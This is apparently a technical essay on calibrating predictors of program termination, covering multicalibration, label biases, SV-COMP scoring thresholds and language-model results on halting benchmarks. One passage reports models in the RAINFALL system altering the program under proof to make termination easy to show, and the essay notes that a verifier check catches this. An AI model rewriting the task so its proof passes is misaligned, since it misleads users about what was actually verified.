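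Randomizing isn't always necessary. Foster and Hart describe deterministic methods that achieve a weaker standard, continuous calibration, which partly pools nearby credences. Logical inductors can similarly be calibrated on programs like D if we group credences close to the threshold.

The method above doesn't examine what it is forecasting, so with enough feedback it would be calibrated on halting, rain or football results. Good calibration is therefore no evidence that a predictor understands programs, which is why Foster and Hart recommend testing experts by the Brier score. Calibration is still useful because people act on stated credences. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) describes how developers may accept insecure code because the model that wrote it expresses high confidence.

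### Calibration within every recognizable group

A stricter kind of calibration, which must also hold within groups of inputs, requires some understanding of the program. If a loop starts from a random whole number from 1 to 100 and subtracts 2 until it reaches 0, a predictor that always gives a 1/2 probability of halting is calibrated overall, because half the starting numbers are even. It is not calibrated on the odd starting numbers, from which the loop never halts.

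Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, define multicalibration to rule this out. A predictor is multicalibrated with error α over a family of groups, which may overlap, if it is calibrated to within α inside each group, apart from a small fraction of cases. They developed the definition to protect people from unfair predictions based on their group, such as borrowers who would repay a loan but belong to a community in which most don't. For programs, the groups could be all programs with nested loops, all recursive programs, or all programs that a given short test accepts.

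A predictor can reach this standard by repeated correction. We look for a group in which the programs given a particular credence halt noticeably more or less often than that credence implies. Then we shift their credences by the difference and look again. Shifting the credences of a share m of all programs by a difference d lowers the Brier score by md². In the loop example, the first correction moves the credence for odd starting values from 1/2 to 0, which lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.125. The second moves the credence for even starting values from 1/2 to 1, which lowers the score to 0. The corrections never make the predictor less accurate, and they must end because the Brier score can't go below 0.

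The family of groups has to match the reasoner's computing power. If it included "all programs that halt", only a perfect predictor would pass. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to demand accuracy on every group that an efficient test can pick out, but not on a group that nobody could have picked out in advance. The argument for a credence of 1/2 in the millionth center cell of Rule 30 used the same standard.

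They also prove an upper bound on the size such a predictor needs. If circuits with s gates can recognize the groups, and each group contains at least a share γ of all cases, there is a multicalibrated predictor whose size is at most proportional to s/(α⁴γ), however hard the true answers are to compute. With α and γ both 0.1, the factor multiplying s is 100,000, before including the constant of proportionality.

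*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) turns the same idea into a test like the one for pseudorandom bits. An auditor sees a random program and an outcome, "halts" or "never halts". The outcome is either the real one or one drawn at random, with "halts" given the probability the predictor assigned to it. The predictor passes with error ε if every auditor within a given computing limit accepts the two kinds of outcome with probabilities that differ by at most ε. The real outcomes may be fully determined, as they are for programs. If half the programs halt and no auditor within the limit can tell which, a predictor that always answers 1/2 passes.

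Dwork and colleagues prove that if the auditor also sees the predictor's credence for the program in question, this test is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. The test becomes much harder to pass if the auditor can also ask the predictor about other programs.

Rule 30 illustrates why. Suppose the questions are about cells in rows 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000, each row equally often, and the auditor has time to run the rule for only a thousand steps. A predictor gives the correct colors for row 1,000 and answers 1/2 for all later rows. If there is no shortcut, an auditor who can't ask further questions can't detect the problem. An auditor who can ask them can request all the colors in row 1,000, then run the rule for a thousand steps from there to get row 2,000. The real outcomes for that row always match the auditor's calculation, while outcomes sampled using the predictor's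 1/2 match only half the time. To pass, the predictor must give the correct colors for row 2,000, but the auditor can then use those to check row 3,000, and so on. The predictor must therefore give correct colors all the way to row 10,000, which the auditor could not have computed alone.

The proof by Dwork and colleagues uses a similar chain of harder and harder questions. One version assumes that counting groups of k mutually connected points in a network can't be done much faster than known methods allow, the same sort of assumption as those refuted in 2026. Another needs only the much safer assumption that some problems solvable with polynomial memory can't be solved in polynomial time, even with coin tosses.

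Anyone evaluating a program predictor should therefore ask it related questions. For example, a program that hasn't halted yet should get the same credence as a copy that starts one step later. Passing shows that no auditor with that budget can prove the credences are far from the truth but, as Dwork and colleagues stress, it doesn't prove that they are close.

### Programs whose true answer nobody knows

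All these scores compare credences with outcomes. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. But nobody ever observes a program running forever, so the true answer, or label, of "never halts" has to come from a proof. Calibration about halting can therefore be measured only on programs whose halting status is known.

Suppose a predictor gives each of 400 programs a 0.9 probability of halting. People have settled 300 of them, and 270 of those halt, which matches the prediction. Depending on the other 100, the share of all 400 that halt could be anywhere from 67.5 to 92.5 percent. We can't assume that the unsettled programs halt at the same rate as the settled ones, because programs that halt quickly can be settled just by running them, and the rest are harder to settle. Among the busy beaver machines, for example, a much smaller share of the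 hard ones turned out to halt.

One remedy is to ask instead whether the program halts within T steps on a given input. Running the program for T steps always gives the answer, so no programs have to be left out of the score. Steps are a better unit than seconds because the number of seconds depends on the computer. This question suits someone who wants to know whether a job will finish overnight, but it can't test a credence that a program still running after T steps will ever halt.

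Another remedy is to treat a timeout as non-termination. Alon and David (2022), in *Using Graph Neural Networks for Program Termination*, did this because few programs come with labels. They generated 1,900 programs, ran each on many inputs, and labeled a program non-terminating if any of its runs reached a time limit.

Such labels can be wrong in both directions. If the loop that subtracts 2 uses 32-bit numbers that wrap around, it halts when started from −2, but only after about 2.1 billion rounds. That takes 21 seconds at 100 million rounds a second, so a five-second limit would give it the false label "runs forever". A program that loops forever only when its input is 123,456,789 will almost certainly get the false label "terminates", because a thousand random 32-bit inputs have less than a one in a million chance of including that number.

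Wrong labels can make a well-calibrated predictor look miscalibrated. If 3 percent of halting programs run past the time limit and are labeled as non-halting, a predictor that rightly gives such programs credences near 1 of halting will seem overconfident. A predictor trained on these labels will learn to predict whether a program finishes within the limit, and will seem well calibrated when tested on labels made the same way.

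*CWM*, the paper on the Code World Model, uses timeouts more cautiously. Its test has 230 short Python programs translated from C. Their labels came from existing benchmarks, and people checked that each label was still right after translation. A model that answered "runs forever" also had to name an input, and the test accepted the input if the program was still running after five seconds. If a program ran forever on some other input but was only slow on the one the model named, the model could still get credit, so its score could be too high but never too low.

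The safest labels are proofs. You can prove that a program terminates by finding a ranking function, which gives each state of the program a value that falls by at least some fixed amount at every step and can't go below a certain limit. For the loop that subtracts 2 from x, started from a positive even number, x itself is a ranking function. Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, train a neural network to produce values that fall along sample runs, then use symbolic reasoning to check that they fall on every possible run. If the check succeeds, the label is certain, even though the network was trained only on sample runs.

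However, proved labels cover only programs that the provers can settle, and these tend to be the easier ones. A predictor that has learned to imitate a prover will look especially good on the programs that prover labeled.

| Source of labels | Programs it covers | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Running for T steps, and asking only about T steps | All | None for that question, but it leaves out later halting |
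| Timeouts as a proxy | All | Slow programs count as running forever, and rare bad inputs go unnoticed |
| Proofs | Those that someone has settled | Hard programs are missing |

Recording credences about unsettled programs and scoring them as proofs arrive partly remedies the last problem. BusyBeaverWiki's list of undecided six-state machines roughly halved between February and October 2026, so someone who had stated a credence for each machine in February could by now have scored about half of them. The remaining machines are probably harder, but the settled ones would still be a much better test than programs that were easy to settle from the start.

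Calibration also depends on the mix of programs. The Code World Model's test set has 115 programs that terminate and 115 that don't, and Alon and David also balanced their generated programs. In real software, according to *CWM*, there are typically hundreds or thousands of terminating loops for every one that runs forever. Suppose a predictor is calibrated on a balanced set and has a credence of 0.95 that a loop runs forever, which is odds of 19 to 1. If terminating loops are a thousand times as common in practice, and the loops of each kind are otherwise similar to those in the balanced set, the odds become 19 to 1,000, and the credence should be about 0.02.

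### How sure to be before answering in SV-COMP

In SV-COMP, a tool answers "terminates" or "runs forever", or gives no answer, and doesn't report a credence. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) lists the points for each outcome. A tool gains 2 points for a correct "terminates" and loses 32 for a wrong one. It gains 1 point for a correct "runs forever", but only if a separate program, called a validator, confirms the tool's witness, and it loses 16 for a wrong one. It scores 0 if it gives no answer.

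These points imply how confident a tool should be before it answers. With credence p that the program terminates, the expected score for saying so is

2p − 32(1 − p) = 34p − 32,

which is positive only if p is above 32/34, or 94.1 percent. For "runs forever", let q be the credence that the program runs forever, and v the probability that the validator confirms the witness if it does. The expected score is

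qv − 16(1 − q),

which is positive only if q is above 16/(16 + v).

| Answer | Average points if right | Points if wrong | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminates | 2 | −32 | 94.1% |
| Runs forever, witness always valid | 1 | −16 | 94.1% |
| Runs forever, witness valid 41.4% of the time | 0.414 | −16 | 97.5% |

A wrong "terminates" carries twice the penalty of a wrong "does not terminate" because missing an endless loop is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. But a correct "terminates" also carries twice the reward, so with perfect witnesses both answers require the same confidence. The 41.4 percent figure is the best result among the five language models in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*.

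A tool that can run a validator itself should answer only when the validator confirms its witness, instead of using the 97.5 percent threshold. Confirmation gives the tool a proof, so it can answer safely. If the validator rejects the witness, a correct answer would earn no points and a wrong one would still lose 16, so the tool has nothing to gain by answering, however confident it is.

The thresholds show why calibration matters for decisions. In the earlier example with three groups of tasks, the calibrated predictor should answer "terminates" for the 600 tasks with credence 0.98, which scores 588 × 2 − 12 × 32 = 792 points. For the 300 tasks with credence 0.06, its credence that they run forever is 94 percent, just below the threshold. Answering would lose 6 points even with perfect witnesses, so it should give no answer. The predictor that assigns 0.80 and 0.20 sorts the tasks equally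 well, but its credences never reach a threshold, so it scores 0, the same as the constant predictor. A tool that answered "terminates" every time would score −9,696.

The SV-COMP score depends only on which side of a threshold a credence falls, so 0.95 counts the same as 0.9999. A tool could therefore do well in SV-COMP and still give poor advice to someone who needs to be only 60 percent sure. The Brier score covers every threshold. Suppose we say "halts" whenever our credence is above t and "never halts" otherwise, with a penalty of 2t for wrongly saying "halts" and 2(1 − t) for wrongly saying "never halts". The average penalty over all values of t from 0 to 1 is exactly the Brier penalty.

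SV-COMP counts an answer as correct if it matches the one recorded for the task, so it too tests only programs that someone has classified. Participants can challenge a recorded answer, and the organizers leave a task out of the scoring if its recorded answer changes after a fixed date. In 2026 a tool could earn the 2 points for a correct "terminates" without a confirmed proof, but SV-COMP has announced that validating termination proofs will be mandatory from 2027. If a correct "terminates" earns points only with a confirmed proof, the threshold credence for giving that answer will be 16/(16 + w), where w is the probability that a validator confirms the tool's proof when the program does terminate. A tool whose proofs for such programs are confirmed half the time would need a credence of 97 percent.

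## How well language models predict termination

SV-COMP's scoring is designed for verification tools, but it works for any program predictor that can decline to answer. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Oren Sultan and colleagues used it to test five language models on the 2,328 C programs in the competition's 2025 termination category. Four are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Code World Model (CWM) and Qwen3-32B. The fifth is GPT-4o, an older non-reasoning model.

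Each model got the same prompt, which contained the program, two worked examples, and a warning that wrong answers lose points. The model could answer that the program terminates on all inputs, answer that the program can run forever, or say it couldn't tell. Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers per program from each model.

### One answer or ten votes

The answers were scored in two ways. The first uses one of the 20 answers, picked at random. The second uses ten, and the model gives a verdict only if all the votes for "terminates" or "runs forever" agree.

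| Model | Score, one answer | Score, ten votes | No verdict, one answer | No verdict, ten votes | F1, terminates | F1, runs forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.5% | 3% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 0.3% | 8% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 6% | 22% | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 2% | 23% | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 26% | 30% | 0.73 | 0.49 |

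The highest possible score is 4,079. PROTON, the tool that won in 2025, scored 3,685, followed by UAutomizer with 3,334 and AProVE with 2,219. With ten votes, GPT-5 and Claude would have come second and third.

The last two columns are for single answers. The F1 score for "terminates" is 2c/(a + b), where c is the number of correct "terminates" answers, a is the number of times the model gives that answer, and b is the number of programs that terminate. A predictor that always answers "terminates" gets an F1 of 0.79 for "terminates" and 0 for "runs forever". GPT-4o scores below 0.79 for "terminates", partly because F1 counts a missing verdict as a mistake. For the same reason, using ten votes lowers Claude's F1 for "runs forever" to 0.89, even though it raises Claude's SV-COMP score.

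Voting helps because a wrong answer loses far more points than a right answer gains. Suppose a program terminates, and each answer is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A single answer then scores 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 16 = 0.2 points on average. The ten votes are all correct with probability 0.35 and almost never all wrong, so voting scores about 0.35 × 2 = 0.7 points on average.

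The exact ranking means little, because a single wrong answer can change it. SV-COMP gives its four categories of termination tasks equal weight, although the smallest has 34 programs and the largest has 1,820, so one program in the smallest category counts as much as 54 in the largest. A wrong "terminates" in the smallest category lowers a score by about 550 points, and GPT-5 is only 165 points behind PROTON.

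The conditions also differed. Medley and Manolios (2026) point out in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* that the models never entered SV-COMP, where time and hardware limits would probably have hindered them. On the other hand, Sultan and colleagues checked witnesses with only one validator, while SV-COMP accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it.

### Right answers without valid evidence

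A model that predicted a program would run forever also had to supply a graph as a witness. The graph's nodes stand for program states and its edges for lines of code, and it has to lead from the start of the program into a cycle. UAutomizer, which can also validate witnesses, then checked whether a real run could follow the graph forever.

About 97 percent of GPT-5's "runs forever" answers were right, and it missed fewer than 2 percent of the programs that can run forever. But only 41.4 percent of its correct "runs forever" answers came with a valid witness, compared with 40.7 percent for Claude and between 25 and 31 percent for the other three models. Formatting errors explain little of this failure. All of GPT-5's witness graphs were well formed, and the validator rejected the invalid ones for their content.

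Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler format, the divergence precondition, which is a logical formula that describes exactly the inputs on which a program runs forever. For the loop that subtracts 2 from x until it reaches 0, with integers of any size, the right formula is "x is odd or x < 0". The formula "x = 7" would leave out most of these inputs, and "x ≠ 0" would wrongly include 6. An answer counted as correct only if the theorem prover Z3 found it equivalent to a handwritten formula.

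On 40 short programs with at most two inputs, Claude gave the right formula 87 percent of the time and a valid graph 80 percent. The figures were 85 and 77 percent for Qwen3-32B, and 82 and 75 percent for CWM. On another 40 programs, whose conditions involve products or squares, Claude gave the right formula 77 percent of the time. It typically overlooked a check before the loop or found only some of the bad inputs when it made mistakes.

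So the format explains only a small part of the trouble with witnesses. Claude's graphs were valid far more often on the short programs than on the full set, which suggests that program size matters more. A new program also has no human answer to compare a formula with, and someone would still have to prove that the program runs forever on the inputs the formula describes.

The models' "terminates" answers came with no evidence. *Transition Invariants Revisited* (Beyer, Jankola and Lingsch-Rosenfeld, 2026) explains that the standard witness formats don't cover termination, and proposes extending them with transition invariants, which are relations that hold between any state in a run and every later one. For the loop that subtracts 2, started from a positive even number, one such relation is that x is above 0 in the earlier state and smaller in the later one. A whole number can't keep decreasing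 while staying above 0, so the loop must stop.

### Longer programs and multi-threaded ones

Scores fell as programs got longer. The programs that GPT-5 wrongly said would terminate averaged about 13,500 tokens, compared with 4,400 for those it correctly said would terminate. Length may not be the cause, since longer programs also tend to have more variables and more complicated control flow.

Nearly half of the programs GPT-5 got wrong were multi-threaded, though such programs make up only about 6 percent of the set. In a multi-threaded program, several sequences of instructions run at once and can interleave in many ways. GPT-5 failed on 15 percent of these, mostly by predicting that a terminating program could run forever. It made almost no mistakes on programs that test simple loops, arrays or recursion.

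About a quarter of the set belongs to one family, product-lines, which consists of many variants of a few programs. GPT-5 failed on only 1.3 percent of these variants. Its high overall score is therefore based on fewer than 2,328 independent tests.

### Could the models have memorized the answers?

SV-COMP publishes its programs together with the correct verdicts, so a model may have seen both in training. Sultan and colleagues think memorization is an unlikely explanation for their results, but some of their reasons are weak. They point out that scores fall as programs get longer and that GPT-4o does much worse than the reasoning models. But longer programs are also harder to memorize, and GPT-4o is a weaker model in general.

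They also cite the many invalid witnesses as a sign that the models reason incompletely rather than recall answers. If anything, invalid witnesses suggest recall. The published answer says only whether the program terminates, so a model that had memorized it would be right about termination but have no witness. Renaming functions and variables made no difference, which is better evidence against recall, but they report this only for CWM's test programs, and a model might still recognize a renamed program by its structure.

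The best evidence that language models can analyze short programs comes from the precondition format. The models found most of the answers even though none were available online in that format. This result doesn't settle how the models handle long programs.

Medley and Manolios reduced the risk of memorization by combining 42 terminating functions from a university course and past competitions into new problems. In the simplest combination, an extra yes-or-no input decides which of two functions runs. They asked two open-weight models to find a ranking function that the theorem prover ACL2s would accept.

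Suppose a model solves one function with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.7. If it handled the two parts separately, it should solve the combination with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, because adding the two ranking functions gives one that works for both. Medley and Manolios tested the stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, on ten combinations. On seven of them, its success rate was no better than the product of its rates on the two parts, and often worse, even when the prompt explained how to split the problem. Medley and Manolios chose these ten because they were hard, so the shortfall is probably smaller for typical combinations. Still, a model that can analyze two functions should not have much trouble with a switch between them, so these failures suggest that it relies partly on familiar patterns.

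### Short Python programs and small networks

Three language models got these scores on the balanced set of short Python programs from *CWM*, where always answering "terminates" gets 50 percent:

| Model | Answering directly | Asked to think step by step | Trained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 37% | 55% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49% | 68% | 94% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43% | 48% | Not applicable |

Direct answers did worse than always giving the same answer, partly because an answer of "runs forever" had to include a supporting input. The Meta team had expected the test to be hard and was surprised by the 94 percent. The team warns that small, self-contained programs are a poor guide to bugs in large codebases. Both models did worse on the SV-COMP programs.

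CWM was trained on execution traces, none of which shows an endless run. This training gave it no advantage over Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of the same size, in predicting termination.

In *Transformers for Program Termination*, Alon and David (2026) trained small transformers to classify programs as terminating or non-terminating directly from source code. Because non-terminating examples are extremely scarce, they used training methods that give these examples more weight, then combined networks trained in different ways. The combinations outperformed both any single network and the off-the-shelf language models they tried.

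Giving the rare class more weight can improve classification, but it distorts credences. If each non-terminating example counts ten times in training, the network learns odds of running forever that are ten times too high. For a program with a 1 percent chance of running forever, its output would be about 9 percent. To correct this, users have to divide the odds by ten or recalibrate the network on programs in their natural proportions.

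### Letting a checker confirm the guess

Several groups use a language model only to guess why a program terminates, and leave the proof to a verifier. An example from Medley and Manolios, rewritten in Python, shows why this division of labor makes sense:

```
while x >= 0:
    x, y = x + y, y - 1
```

Starting from x = 3 and y = 2, x takes the values 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3, 0 and −4, so x is not a ranking function. However, (y + 1)² + 2x is one, because it falls by exactly 1 in every round, from 15 to 14 to 13 and so on, and can't be negative while x is at least 0. Finding this expression takes some ingenuity, though one line of algebra is enough to check it.

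*Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* (2024) describes LOOPY, an early system of this kind for C programs. The newer LIFT prompts the model for an upper limit on the number of loop iterations instead of a ranking function. If a limit fails the check, LIFT sends the model the reason and prompts it again. LIFT proved that 152 of 171 test programs terminate, according to *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification*.

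Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) returned to ranking functions in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*. Their system, RAINFALL, marks four places in a program where the model can add code that tracks a ranking function and asserts that it keeps decreasing. RAINFALL then checks that the model has not changed the original program, that no required assertion is missing, and that the assertions always hold. The first check is necessary because models sometimes change the program. In one of the paper's examples, the model replaces `x = x - y` with `x = x - 1`, which makes termination easy to prove, but the proof doesn't apply to the original program.

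They compared RAINFALL with other systems on 358 C programs, all of which terminate:

| System | Programs proved to terminate |
|---|---|
| RAINFALL, first attempt | 302 |
| RAINFALL, up to six attempts | 333 |
| LOOPY | 314 |
| PROTON | 311 |
| UAutomizer | 283 |
| AProVE | 282 |

RAINFALL used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash here, but Li and colleagues also tried other 2026 models on 170 of the programs. GPT-5.5 solved 163, DeepSeek 161 and Claude Opus 4.7 160, so the choice among these three hardly mattered. In three of DeepSeek's nine failures, the ranking function was valid, but the verifier, UAutomizer, needed more than the 60 seconds it was allowed.

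Li and colleagues acknowledge that these models may also have seen the test programs in training, so RAINFALL may do worse on new programs. Prior exposure doesn't invalidate a proof that passes the checks, but the checker or its assumptions could still be wrong. For example, Li and colleagues ignore integer overflow, so a proof might not apply to a program whose numbers wrap around.

A failure to find a proof is harder to interpret, because what it implies depends on how common termination is. RAINFALL fails on about 7 percent of terminating programs and, if the checker is sound, on every program that can run forever. Suppose these rates hold generally. If 65.6 percent of programs terminate, as in SV-COMP 2025, a failure should lower the credence in termination from 66 to 12 percent. If there are a thousand terminating loops for every endless one, the credence should still be about 99 percent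 after a failure.

Verifiers can split up problems as well as check answers. Because gpt-oss-120b was bad at splitting problems, Medley and Manolios had ACL2s break each function into simple loops and gave the model only the loops that ACL2s couldn't handle. This method solved 39 percent more problems than the model did without help, and more than three times as many as ACL2s's own analysis.

Researchers have done less work on combining models and checkers for programs that run forever. In a preliminary experiment, Medley and Manolios found that GPT-5 could produce a witness for a program that no entrant in the 2025 Termination Competition had shown to run forever.

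### Measuring confidence

Sultan and colleagues treat the rate of missing verdicts as a measure of calibration, and suggest that GPT-5 is better calibrated because it gains so little from voting. But a small gain is a sign of consistency rather than calibration, because a model that gives the same verdict all 20 times gains nothing from voting, even if the verdict is wrong.

We could use the 20 answers to measure calibration. If 17 of the answers for a program are "terminates", we can read that as a credence of 0.85 and compute a Brier score over all programs. Sultan and colleagues instead report SV-COMP and F1 scores, which measure how good the verdicts are.

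The reliability of a "runs forever" answer also depends on the mix of programs. GPT-5 wrongly gave that answer for about 1.7 percent of terminating programs, so if there were a thousand terminating loops for every endless one, only about 6 percent of its "runs forever" answers would be correct.

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* compares the drawbacks of several ways to get a confidence level from a language model. Reading the probabilities of individual tokens requires access that companies don't always provide, and sampling many answers takes a lot of computation. Asking the model how confident it is takes little computation, but the number it gives may reflect patterns in language more than real uncertainty.

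In *Open the Oyster*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about single runs of short Python functions, such as what a function returns or which line runs next, and had them give a percentage for how likely each answer was to be right. They don't list the average stated confidence c, but we can solve for it from two scores they report, the Brier score B and a performance score 1 − B/(c(1 − c)). They also report the average distance E between confidence and outcome, which means accuracy must lie between c − E and 2 − c − E.

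| Model | Question | Average confidence | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Output | 98% | 94–99% | 0.017 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Output | 90% | 56–76% | 0.257 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Output | 93% | 40–53% | 0.477 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Next line | 93% | 65–78% | 0.232 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Next line | 94% | 56–68% | 0.326 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Next line | 95% | 14–24% | 0.764 |

Average confidence is at least 90 percent in every row, while accuracy ranges from under 25 percent to nearly 100 percent. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the three, looks well calibrated on outputs mainly because it is almost always right. When the questions get harder, its accuracy falls much further than its confidence. Always stating 50 percent confidence would give a Brier score of 0.25, better than four of the six results.

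Wang and colleagues also asked each model to imagine that its answer was wrong and then state its confidence again. This improved DeepSeek-V3's Brier score on predicting outputs from 0.257 to 0.194, because the model had been overconfident. But it worsened Qwen3-14B's score on predicting whether a given line would run from 0.048 to 0.285, because that model was usually right and had good reason to be confident.

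Combining this method with Platt scaling gave the best results. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that maps stated confidence to the observed frequency of right answers, which requires a set of similar questions with known answers.

This study asks only about finite runs, and its models date from 2025 or earlier. No comparable study of models' stated confidence about termination seems to exist. A user who is told that a program is 95 percent likely to halt therefore has reason to check how often that model has been right when it gave that figure for similar programs.

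### Why this doesn't conflict with undecidability

Language models do worse than specialized solvers on planning problems and on SAT, the general form of 3-SAT. Both are decidable, at least in the forms tested. Sultan and colleagues contrast this with termination, which is undecidable but on which the models nearly match specialized tools. They suggest that undecidable problems may suit language models because solving them depends on heuristics rather than exhaustive search. They also mention that SAT and planning problems are often artificially generated, while SV-COMP's programs come from a community of contributors and are closer to ordinary code.

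The second explanation is more convincing. Undecidability doesn't determine how hard any particular set of 2,328 programs is. Good SAT solvers also rely on heuristics, but unlike a language model, they can try millions of combinations with very little computation. The programs in SV-COMP often have a short reason for halting or not halting, and language models are good at finding such reasons.

Whether a loop terminates usually has a simple explanation, because people write most loops to finish. The programmer typically has a counter or a shrinking list in mind, and the counter or the list's length often serves as a ranking function. When a loop runs forever by mistake, the cause is often equally simple, such as a counter that never changes. SV-COMP also leaves out programs that nobody can classify.

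A perfect score would be consistent with Turing's theorem, since a lookup table of the 2,328 verdicts would also achieve one. The diagonal argument applies to language models too, but the programs submitted to SV-COMP don't query a model about their own termination and then do the opposite of what it predicts.

Small programs can also be hard to predict even when they don't refer to a predictor. The six-state Turing machines that remain undecided, even with help from AI models, are far shorter than the typical SV-COMP program. But nobody designed them to finish, and there may be no short explanation of whether they do.
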